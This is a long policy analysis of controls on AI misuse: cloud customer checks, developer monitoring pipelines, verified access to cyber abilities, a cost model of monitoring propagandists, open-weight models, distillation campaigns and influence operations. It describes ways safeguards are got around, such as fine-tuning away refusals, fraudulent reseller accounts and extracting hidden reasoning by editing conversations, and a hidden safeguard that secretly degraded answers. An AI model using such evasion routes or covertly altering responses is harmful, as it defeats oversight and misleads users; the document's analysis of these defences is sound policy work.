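On 29 January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for American companies that rent out servers, storage and networks, known as infrastructure as a service. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the rule's two main duties would require providers to run a "Customer Identification Program" for foreign customers and to report transactions that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The duties would also extend to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

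The proposal covered far more companies than a scheme for frontier AI needs. Its definition of infrastructure included proxy services, content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) and services that translate web addresses into IP addresses, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Providers would have had to identify all their foreign customers, however little computing they bought. Critics said this would harm privacy and American competitiveness without stopping many attackers. The proposal also left out American customers, who can misuse a model just as easily.

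The US government's powers to cut off customers were also narrow. Heim and colleagues note that it could order restrictions on foreign customers, or whole jurisdictions, with a demonstrated pattern of using American infrastructure for malicious cyber activity. It had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be misused later.

Public comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the rule is still a proposal. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two executive orders, one from 2021 on cyber threats and Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, so the AI reports lost their basis but the customer checks did not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws,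 still listed the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text. In December 2026 Microsoft was still asking the US government to make such checks compulsory, which suggests they were not yet required.

Other governments offer few finished rules to copy. California's legislature passed customer checks for large computing clusters in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The EU's AI Act places its duties on model developers rather than on companies that rent out chips. The November 2026 remote-access rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, but its purpose is to find companies from particular countries. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from the identity-checking company VOVE ID, says that American export licences for advanced chips have included know-your-customer (KYC) conditions since January 2026. So far, customer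 checks have become binding mainly as a condition of getting chips.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a white paper published on 8 December 2026, calls for much more extensive customer checks, with KYC at several points along the supply chain. Providers would identify anyone obtaining frontier-scale compute or "elevated access to high-risk capabilities", along with whoever ultimately controls that access. They would also watch for signs of compromised accounts, evasion of the rules or serious misuse. The checks would cover intermediaries such as resellers too, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

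It makes sense to check customers at several points because no single company sees the whole chain. A cloud provider may know that a reseller rented 5,000 chips without knowing who used them. The reseller knows its customers, and a developer that offers a model through the reseller can see the requests made to the model. Identity checks on a model's users are a separate control, but they could use the same ownership records.

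Microsoft also wants governments to agree on a common international baseline, with shared triggers for closer checks and minimum standards for verifying customers and owners, monitoring them, keeping records and sharing information. The paper also proposes laws that would let governments respond to a dangerous capability in stages, from demanding information, tests or safeguards to imposing "restrictions on access to resources such as computing power". This would fill the gap in the 2024 proposal, because a government could act before a customer had done any harm. However, it would be much harder to decide in advance which capabilities are dangerous enough to justify intervention than to draft the power itself.

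Microsoft wants governments to regulate the compute it rents out. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers amid rising security* (2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, presents know-your-customer (KYC) checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. The article also reports that open-weight models bring cloud companies customers beyond a few large developers. KYC checks would thus address a risk of open models without reducing the number of customers who rent chips to run them. They could also burden smaller rivals more than Microsoft, which already has compliance staff and says it runs risk-based checks on Foundry, its platform for AI models.

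Microsoft's interests don't make the proposal wrong, and its position has been fairly consistent. Smith was advocating KYC for compute in 2023. In April 2024 Microsoft objected to what it called "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" in the Commerce Department's rule, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Each time, it has favoured checking a few risky customers closely over checking everybody, which is also the cheapest approach for Microsoft.

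Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. KBY Technologies cites press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto even a bipartisan bill, so a voluntary version may come first.

### A job too small to trigger a check

Neither Microsoft's triggers nor a frontier threshold would catch a fraudster who downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters to train away its refusals. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, this takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual formula. The American threshold is about 24 million times higher. One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of top speed, would finish in about 22 minutes and cost about $9 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour.

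Lowering the trigger would not solve this. A student teaching the same model to write better Welsh would rent the same server for the same 22 minutes, and the power use and network traffic would look alike. The difference is in the training examples, which the provider doesn't read. If 20 jobs in 100,000 were malicious, even a monitor that correctly classified 95% of both honest and malicious jobs would flag mostly honest ones. It would catch 19 malicious jobs but also flag about 5,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged job in 260 would be malicious.

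Ordinary KYC checks at sign-up will still stop some people who use stolen cards or appear on sanctions lists. If the police or a bank later identifies a fraudster, the provider can close the account and look for other accounts with the same card, device or address. The provider's records can also help investigators connect a rented server to a person. Fraud victims may not complain for months, so deleting records after 30 days would lose much of this benefit.

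The provider has a better chance of stopping the fraudster if the finished model runs on rented chips. A 22-minute job ends before anyone can react, but a fraud campaign may need a server for weeks, and in that time the provider can receive complaints and shut the server down. If the fraudster downloads the altered model and runs it on a private machine, the provider can't shut it off.

For small jobs, KYC mostly makes it easier to catch people afterwards, which may deter those who use their real names. Someone with a good false identity has much less to fear. Smith's argument about open-weight models is more convincing for large operations. For example, a group that needs thousands of chips to run many copies of a model at once would have to pass a serious ownership check or split its orders among many accounts.

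### Privacy, cost and the power of cloud companies

The loss of privacy depends mainly on how many people the checks cover. A frontier-scale scheme covers large companies, which European data protection law protects much less strictly than individuals. Extending it to everyone who rents eight chips would create files on students, journalists and small businesses. Even records of power use and network traffic can reveal something about a customer's work.

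Proposals differ widely on how much of this a government should see. Heim and colleagues would let providers report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all access and use under verified identities, refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers and open their records to inspectors. The second approach would catch more evasion, including by careless or dishonest providers. It would also give governments a detailed account of who is developing what.

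Foreign customers have reason to worry about such records. Heim and colleagues recount that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would share information with Washington under an agreed procedure. This seems workable for France or Japan but not for countries that distrust each other.

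For small providers, the cost again depends on the rule's scope. A company with 500 chips can't host a frontier training run, so a high threshold would exempt it. A rule like the 2024 proposal would make it build an identification programme for customers who might spend $9 each. Microsoft says large providers should share their checking tools with smaller ones, and that it is ready to do so. Sharing would save small companies money, but they would then depend on a competitor's software to decide whom they could serve.

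Weak checks in one country can undermine strict ones elsewhere. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They also consider a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate checks. Such a club could work against frontier-scale customers, because few countries have enough chips to host them and the United States has most of the world's supply. But a fraudster needs only one server from one company with lax checks, so small jobs are easy to move.

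Strict checks would also give more power to a few companies. The EU has designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). They are the largest cloud providers in the EU and have six months to comply with new obligations (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026). The Commission considers it difficult for customers to switch between providers, so if one of them wrongly cuts off a customer, that customer could lose much of its business before finding another provider.

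NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) points out that Smith proposes risk-based checks, not a general right for cloud companies to choose who may use AI. But these companies can already suspend customers, including some competitors, under their own terms of service. A law could limit that power by defining the grounds for a shut-off, requiring the provider to give reasons and guaranteeing a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Heim and colleagues mention an appeal process only briefly, but it deserves as much attention as the checks because a mistaken shut-off could stop a hospital's AI system.

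## Controlling who may use a served model, and for what

A developer that keeps its model on servers can usually see each user's requests and the model's answers. Chip exporters and cloud companies can't, so they have to judge customers by their names, owners and volume of computation. The developer can also refuse a single request without cutting off the person who sent it.

### One request, from sign-up to police referral

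Suppose someone asks Claude to write a working attack on a flaw in a hospital's remote-login system. The controls act in roughly this order:

1. To open an account, the person accepts a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses. The developer also applies country limits. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. For some abilities it also asks for proof of identity.
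2. When the request arrives, the server checks that the account is active, which abilities it has unlocked and whether it has exceeded its rate limit, which caps use over a given period.
3. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise one kind of misuse, reads the request. If it raises a flag, the system blocks the request or passes it to a less capable model.
4. The main model reads the request and may refuse, because RLHF or similar training taught it to.
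5. A classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.
6. The developer stores the exchange for a time, and software looks for patterns across many requests and accounts.
7. If the software flags the account, a human reviewer decides whether to dismiss the flag, limit the account or suspend it.
8. In rare cases the developer tells the police.

RLHF applies only at the fourth step. The classifiers around it assess a single exchange in seconds, while the later steps assess an account over days or months. The later steps matter because many kinds of misuse look harmless one message at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations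 are probably collecting training data for another model.

Classifiers also flag legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early company data showing that more than 95% of sessions stayed on the new model, but also describes the filters as quite sensitive. That figure covers all kinds of use, and someone who defends networks for a living may trigger the cybersecurity filter every day.

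### Verified access to risky abilities

A penetration tester, paid by a company to break into its systems, sends much the same requests as a criminal. No classifier can reliably tell the two apart from the text alone, so OpenAI and Anthropic now check who the user is and relax the safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI began with GPT-5.3-Codex, in a pilot that its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* calls an "identity and trust-based framework". By April it was relying less on restricting what its models could do and more on verifying users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

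The table gives the terms as of early December 2026, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help page on its Daybreak programme. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a vulnerability is real |
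| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only; up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only; up to 25 users; reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individual adults | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on the GPT-6.2 models |
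| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows an original passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs outside evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses.

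Approved customers still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI leaves the relaxed setting off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. Neither company lets approved customers freely pass their access on to others. A security firm can apply separately to Anthropic to work for clients, and under the basic arrangement those clients see only reports that the firm's staff have reviewed.

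Both companies must decide how much of this work to record. Anthropic requires data retention to watch for misuse, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models. It also requires human review of automated flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support such review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not entitle a customer to have its data deleted immediately, but the customer may already have arranged that separately. Security firms have good reason to want deletion, since logs of their requests may describe unfixed security flaws in a client's network.

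These checks show who users are much better than what they intend to do. An approved tester could still attack a system without permission, and the developer would have to trust the tester's claim that the target had agreed. But a verified name, a capped number of users and stored logs make it much easier to identify the attacker. The security conditions address the risk that someone will steal an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic therefore makes Defense customers replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses) every seven days, and it will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

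The developer also chooses who counts as a defender. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police. These criteria are defensible, but a hospital's security team may fail them just because of the country it is in. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

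Access has widened quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. By December, individuals who passed the checks could use a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, for defensive work with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair vulnerabilities before attackers got similar models. The amount of time defenders have depends mostly on how soon other developers produce such models.

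### What monitoring costs a propagandist

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out how far monitoring could raise the cost of producing propaganda. The model compares a worker who writes every post with one who reviews posts from a language model. Using the language model is cheaper when

(*w* / (*αL*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w* / *L*

Here *w* is the worker's hourly wage, *L* is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, and *α* is how many times faster the worker can review a post than write one. *IC* is the cost of running the model for one post, and *p* is the share of its posts that are good enough to use. Because *IC* is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If reviewing is four times faster than writing, the model saves money when more than about a quarter of its posts are usable.

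Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, from press reports and job advertisements for Russian influence operations. The range for *α*, 2 to 10, was based on studies of programmers. Musser then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. On average, a post written by hand costs $0.44, and a model becomes worthwhile when about 25% of its posts are usable.

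With the average values, generating and reviewing one post costs about $0.10. If 75% are usable, each usable post costs $0.13, which saves $0.31. Over a campaign of 10 million posts, the propagandist saves about $3 million. Musser gets the same result, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Monitoring reduces this saving. Suppose the developer has a chance *λ* of detecting misuse each time the model writes a post, and each detection costs the propagandist *P*, mainly the time needed to open a new account. The cost of a usable post becomes

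(*w* / (*αL*) + *IC* + *Pλ*) / *p*

Musser assumes that a propagandist needs half an hour to two hours to replace an account, costing $6.84 on average. If the developer catches 0.1% of posts, monitoring adds less than a cent to the cost of each usable post. If it catches 4%, monitoring adds about $0.36, which wipes out the saving over writing posts by hand.

That holds only if the propagandist's sole alternative is writing by hand. Suppose there is also an open-weight model, and 70% of its posts are usable, compared with 75% of the monitored model's. The propagandist will switch to it once monitoring costs them more than the difference in quality is worth, and better detection after that will not add to their costs.

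Musser puts this maximum at $740,000 for 10 million posts, with an interval of $44,000 to $3.0 million. That figure is probably too high, because the same paper gives less than $250,000 when the open model is only 90% as good, and that wider gap in quality should raise the maximum. Putting the average values into the equations gives a little under $100,000. On any of these figures, the open model removes at least three-quarters of the cost that monitoring could otherwise impose on the propagandist.

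Running an open model has fixed costs, so small campaigns may still prefer a monitored service. In one of Musser's examples, a propagandist spends $600 on further training so that 85% of an open model's posts are usable. That spending pays off after about 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good service that detects one post in a thousand. Training a model from scratch for $4.6 million pays off only after roughly 410 million posts, so even governments have little reason to do it for propaganda.

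Three of the model's quantities have changed since 2023. Open models have improved so much that their share of usable short posts may now almost match that of served models. If the shares were 97% and 98%, the maximum cost of monitoring would fall to about $11,000 for 10 million posts. Models also need less supervision, and Musser estimated that a fully automated post would cost between $0.0006 and $0.024. Identity checks have raised the third quantity, *P*, at least where developers apply them. If replacing an account cost $100, catching one post in 440 would be enough to wipe out the saving, which now requires catching 3% or 4% of posts. But a higher *P* does not raise the maximum, which depends only on how much worse the open model is.

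Musser's wage data come from a few Russian operations, and the calculation leaves out the upkeep of fake accounts, which may cost more than the writing. It also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method, but some plainly don't bother to. Networks on Twitter posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output. Monitoring will keep catching careless operators like these, and the developer can pass on what it learns about their campaigns. For a careful operator writing short posts, though, monitoring by the model's developer now adds at most a small expense.

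Model quality matters much more for cyberattacks than for propaganda, because a propagandist can discard a bad post, while an attacker has nothing to use if the model can't find a way into a bank. Restricting the best closed model therefore hinders the attacker more, since the attacker loses far more by having to use the best open model instead.

### Open-weight models

All the controls described so far need a provider between the user and the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account to suspend and no rate limit, and nobody else reads the prompts. Further training can also weaken the model's safety training.

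The remaining protection is that open models lag behind closed ones, but the lag is now short. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the Select Committee on the CCP, warns that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones, particularly in cybersecurity.

According to the committee, an American developer tested the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu in September and found that it could build complete exploits without help, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of about five months, at least against attackers who would use Zhipu's model. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not enough for every hospital and water company to install the repairs.

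Attacks of this kind have already happened in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to press reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had downloaded the model rather than used DeepSeek's own service, no provider could have noticed the requests.

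The case for open models is still strong. The committee's investigators asked Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The investigators concluded that American firms adopt these models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can keep its customers' data on its own machines, and a researcher can study the model without a developer's permission. The hospital team that Anthropic turned away could use an open model instead. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that would otherwise decide who may use advanced AI.

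Even the critics in Congress mostly want different open models rather than none. The committee's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that the US startup Reflection AI released its first open model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in early October. An American open model may reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of behaviour that a Chinese developer has built in, but it does nothing about misuse, since a criminal can download Beam as easily as a Chinese model.

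### Copying a closed model through its own interface

Distillation helps explain why the lag is so short. It also lets people use the developer's own service to get around its controls, because a model trained on the service's outputs can acquire its abilities without the classifiers, account checks and logs.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks in which Claude acted as a reward model, so the company was collecting a substitute for the human judgements used in RLHF as well as examples of good answers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

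Banning accounts one by one did little because the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Country limits had pushed the traffic to these resellers but had not stopped it. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of the Select Committee on the CCP the same month that it too had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

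In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports company tests in which a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic already encrypted this reasoning, but users could sometimes get Claude to reveal it by editing earlier parts of a conversation. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot make such edits with the newest models. A two-stage classifier also blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, and Anthropic imposes tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September, it has also charged for blocked requests.

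Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's defenses cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. It also turned away customers who would have bought trillions of tokens, which makes the effort more credible. Other developers have the same financial reason not to block distillers, and those that don't block them will receive the traffic Anthropic turns away.

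These controls also burden honest customers. Anthropic tells developers to update software that edits earlier messages, and says the temporary workaround can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, but a business that sends a million requests could still have several hundred wrongly blocked and be charged for them.

The US government has mostly issued warnings about distillation campaigns. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for the campaigns and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). The next day Michael Kratsios promised in a White House memo to work with American companies to identify the campaigns (AP, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies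 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put any of the six on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou, although Zhipu was already on the list.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate when a developer makes a smaller version of its own model, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. The US complaint is about fake accounts and breaches of contract. Reuters' review of more than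 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents supports the American claim that Chinese developers distill US models. It is much less clear how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation. The three agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' development, but nobody has published a comparison that would show this.

The agencies also advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Anthropic had tried something similar with a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that changed how the model handled such requests. In June it apologised for the safeguard, and it began telling users when a weaker model had taken over, according to WinBuzzer (2026). Secrecy works better against distillers, who can't easily remove bad data they don't know about. But a researcher flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing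 it and might publish results based on them. Telling users about the switch gives that researcher a chance to complain.

### Privacy, suspensions and the police

The best-documented case of a company deciding whether to call the police about a user ended in a mass shooting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada for possible violent activity. A human reviewer examined the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. OpenAI later wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

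Police allege that in February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). The suspect had opened a second account after the ban, which OpenAI discovered only after police published the suspect's name, according to Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

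The first six or seven steps on the list had worked. The software found the account, a person read the messages and the company acted. OpenAI has since changed its policy and says it would now refer the same account to the police. Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack eight months later, since the police would have needed grounds to intervene.

A lower threshold would also do harm. Suppose a developer bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of the owners are planning an attack. Reporting all 10,000 would give the police 2,000 reports for each attacker. Most of the other owners would be novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress, some of whom would stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if it might lead to a police visit. Requiring imminent danger would be too strict, because people may plan an attack for months. Specific threats,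 a named target or access to weapons seem better grounds for a referral than how soon an attack might happen.

The ban may have made matters worse, because it ended the conversations OpenAI could watch and left the user free to start again under another account. Checking every user's identity would have made the second account easier to find, but it would have required hundreds of millions of people to show a passport to use a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their strictest checks for a small group of users who want dangerous abilities, which this user did not need.

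Wrongful suspensions get less attention because the harm is smaller and more scattered. A user banned by mistake can lose years of saved conversations, and a business can lose a service its products depend on. Usually they can appeal only to the company that banned them. A developer that bans people based on a classifier's output should at least have a person review the decision promptly, tell the user which rule was at issue, and let them download their data. A detailed explanation would help a real offender evade detection next time, so it may have to stay general. The download is harder to object to, since it gives users only what they already wrote or read.

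## Acting on the accounts, hosting and payment services that spread AI-made content

When OpenAI closes a propagandist's account, the propagandist can switch to an open-weight model but still needs somewhere to publish. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, used this reasoning to reach its main recommendation. Liu took the case for governing distribution from that report.

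### Six tasks for GPT-3

OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3 before the public could use it. They worked with it as a "human-machine team": a person wrote the prompt, the model produced drafts, and the person picked and edited the best ones. They tried six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, and CSET, which published the report, summarises the results:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
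|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a different viewpoint | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Convincing style; effect on followers unknown |
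| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups | Credible within minutes with human help, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change opinions on Afghanistan and China | Some survey respondents changed their positions |

For the persuasion task, respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. The share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) later found that GPT-3's propaganda persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda from Russia or Iran.

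Newer models no longer have GPT-3's weaknesses, such as losing focus in longer stories. But the survey's findings are still limited because researchers showed respondents the messages, whereas the people running a real campaign have to find their own readers.

Buchanan and colleagues thought GPT-3's writing blended in too well for defenders to rely on identifying who or what wrote a text. They recommended acting on the infrastructure that spreads such text, such as fake accounts. An account has a creation date, a network address and a history of contacts, which a better language model does not hide. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*, Buchanan advises platforms to "crack down on the fake accounts" and predicts that open versions of GPT-3 will probably appear, which they later did.

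### From finished text to an audience

After the text exists, an operator needs several services, usually from different companies:

| Step | Who can interrupt it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Social media accounts | The platform | Operators open new ones, and platforms sometimes close real people's accounts |
| Domain name | The registrar that sold it, or a court | Most new names look innocent |
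| Hosting | The hosting company or content delivery network | The host may be in a country that won't cooperate |
| Advertising | The advertising network or payment company | Much misleading political advertising is legal |
| Amplification | The platform, or the influencer or editor who passes the story on | Real people may repeat what they believe |

Intervening early, when domains are registered, is hard. According to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), people registered about 1,300 domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. A registrar can't refuse them all, and gathering evidence against particular names takes time. When the US Justice Department got court permission in September 2024 to seize 32 domains from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of real news outlets, the campaign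 had been running for about two years.

An operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 used several of these services to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a list of famous experts and a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators connected from Russia through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They had ChatGPT write posts promoting the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. The articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copies of work published elsewhere.

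Most of the operation's posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

OpenAI could ban the ChatGPT accounts but had no control over the institute's website, which only the registrar or the hosting company could take down. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of the institute. The copied articles give the registrar and the host a fairly uncontroversial reason to remove the site, because the real publishers could send the host a copyright complaint and no one would have to judge the site's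 politics.

Operators also come back after being banned. OpenAI banned a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in 2024 and again in 2025. The second time, its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its most-viewed video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media. OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating from category 3 to category 2 after VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, and independent researchers investigated its apparent partnerships with British websites. The operators had probably invented the partnerships and used technical flaws to add their content to the sites without the owners' knowledge.

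Two influence operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 reached many more people by using other people's audiences. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles over fifteen months. The campaign's mass-produced social media comments attracted little attention. A Russian campaign in Latin America hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5, its first high-impact cases.

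These cases complicate Buchanan's advice. Closing fake accounts would have dealt with the Iranian comments, which hardly anyone read, but not the articles. An editor could have stopped those by video-calling an unknown freelancer, a check that no platform or government can make for them.

### How governments warned platforms

After Russia interfered in the 2016 US election, the FBI set up a Foreign Influence Task Force. It met regularly with the large platforms and gave them details of accounts it had linked to foreign governments. The platforms then investigated and decided what to do.

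Platforms could act quickly on government tips. On the Sunday evening before the November 2018 midterms, US law enforcement told Facebook about activity it believed might have foreign links. By Monday night Facebook had blocked about 30 Facebook accounts and 85 Instagram accounts. In 2020 an FBI tip helped Facebook and Twitter find Peace Data, a Russian-run news site that had hired real freelance journalists.

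More contentiously, in 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded complaints from state and local election officials about posts the officials considered false, including posts by Americans.

Governments can also warn the public directly. In 2024 US intelligence officials declassified reports on foreign operations that were experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). That October a video seemed to show someone in Pennsylvania tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. A day later the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that Russians had made it.

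### Murthy v. Missouri and the free-speech objection

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the federal government for pressing platforms to remove posts, mainly about covid-19 and elections. In July 2023 a federal judge barred much of the contact between officials and platforms. That autumn, Meta reported that the government had stopped sharing information about foreign election interference. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the Supreme Court put it on hold.

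In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The majority held that they lacked standing to seek an injunction because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or were likely to cause more. The Court therefore did not decide when persuasion becomes unlawful coercion in such cases. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, it had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

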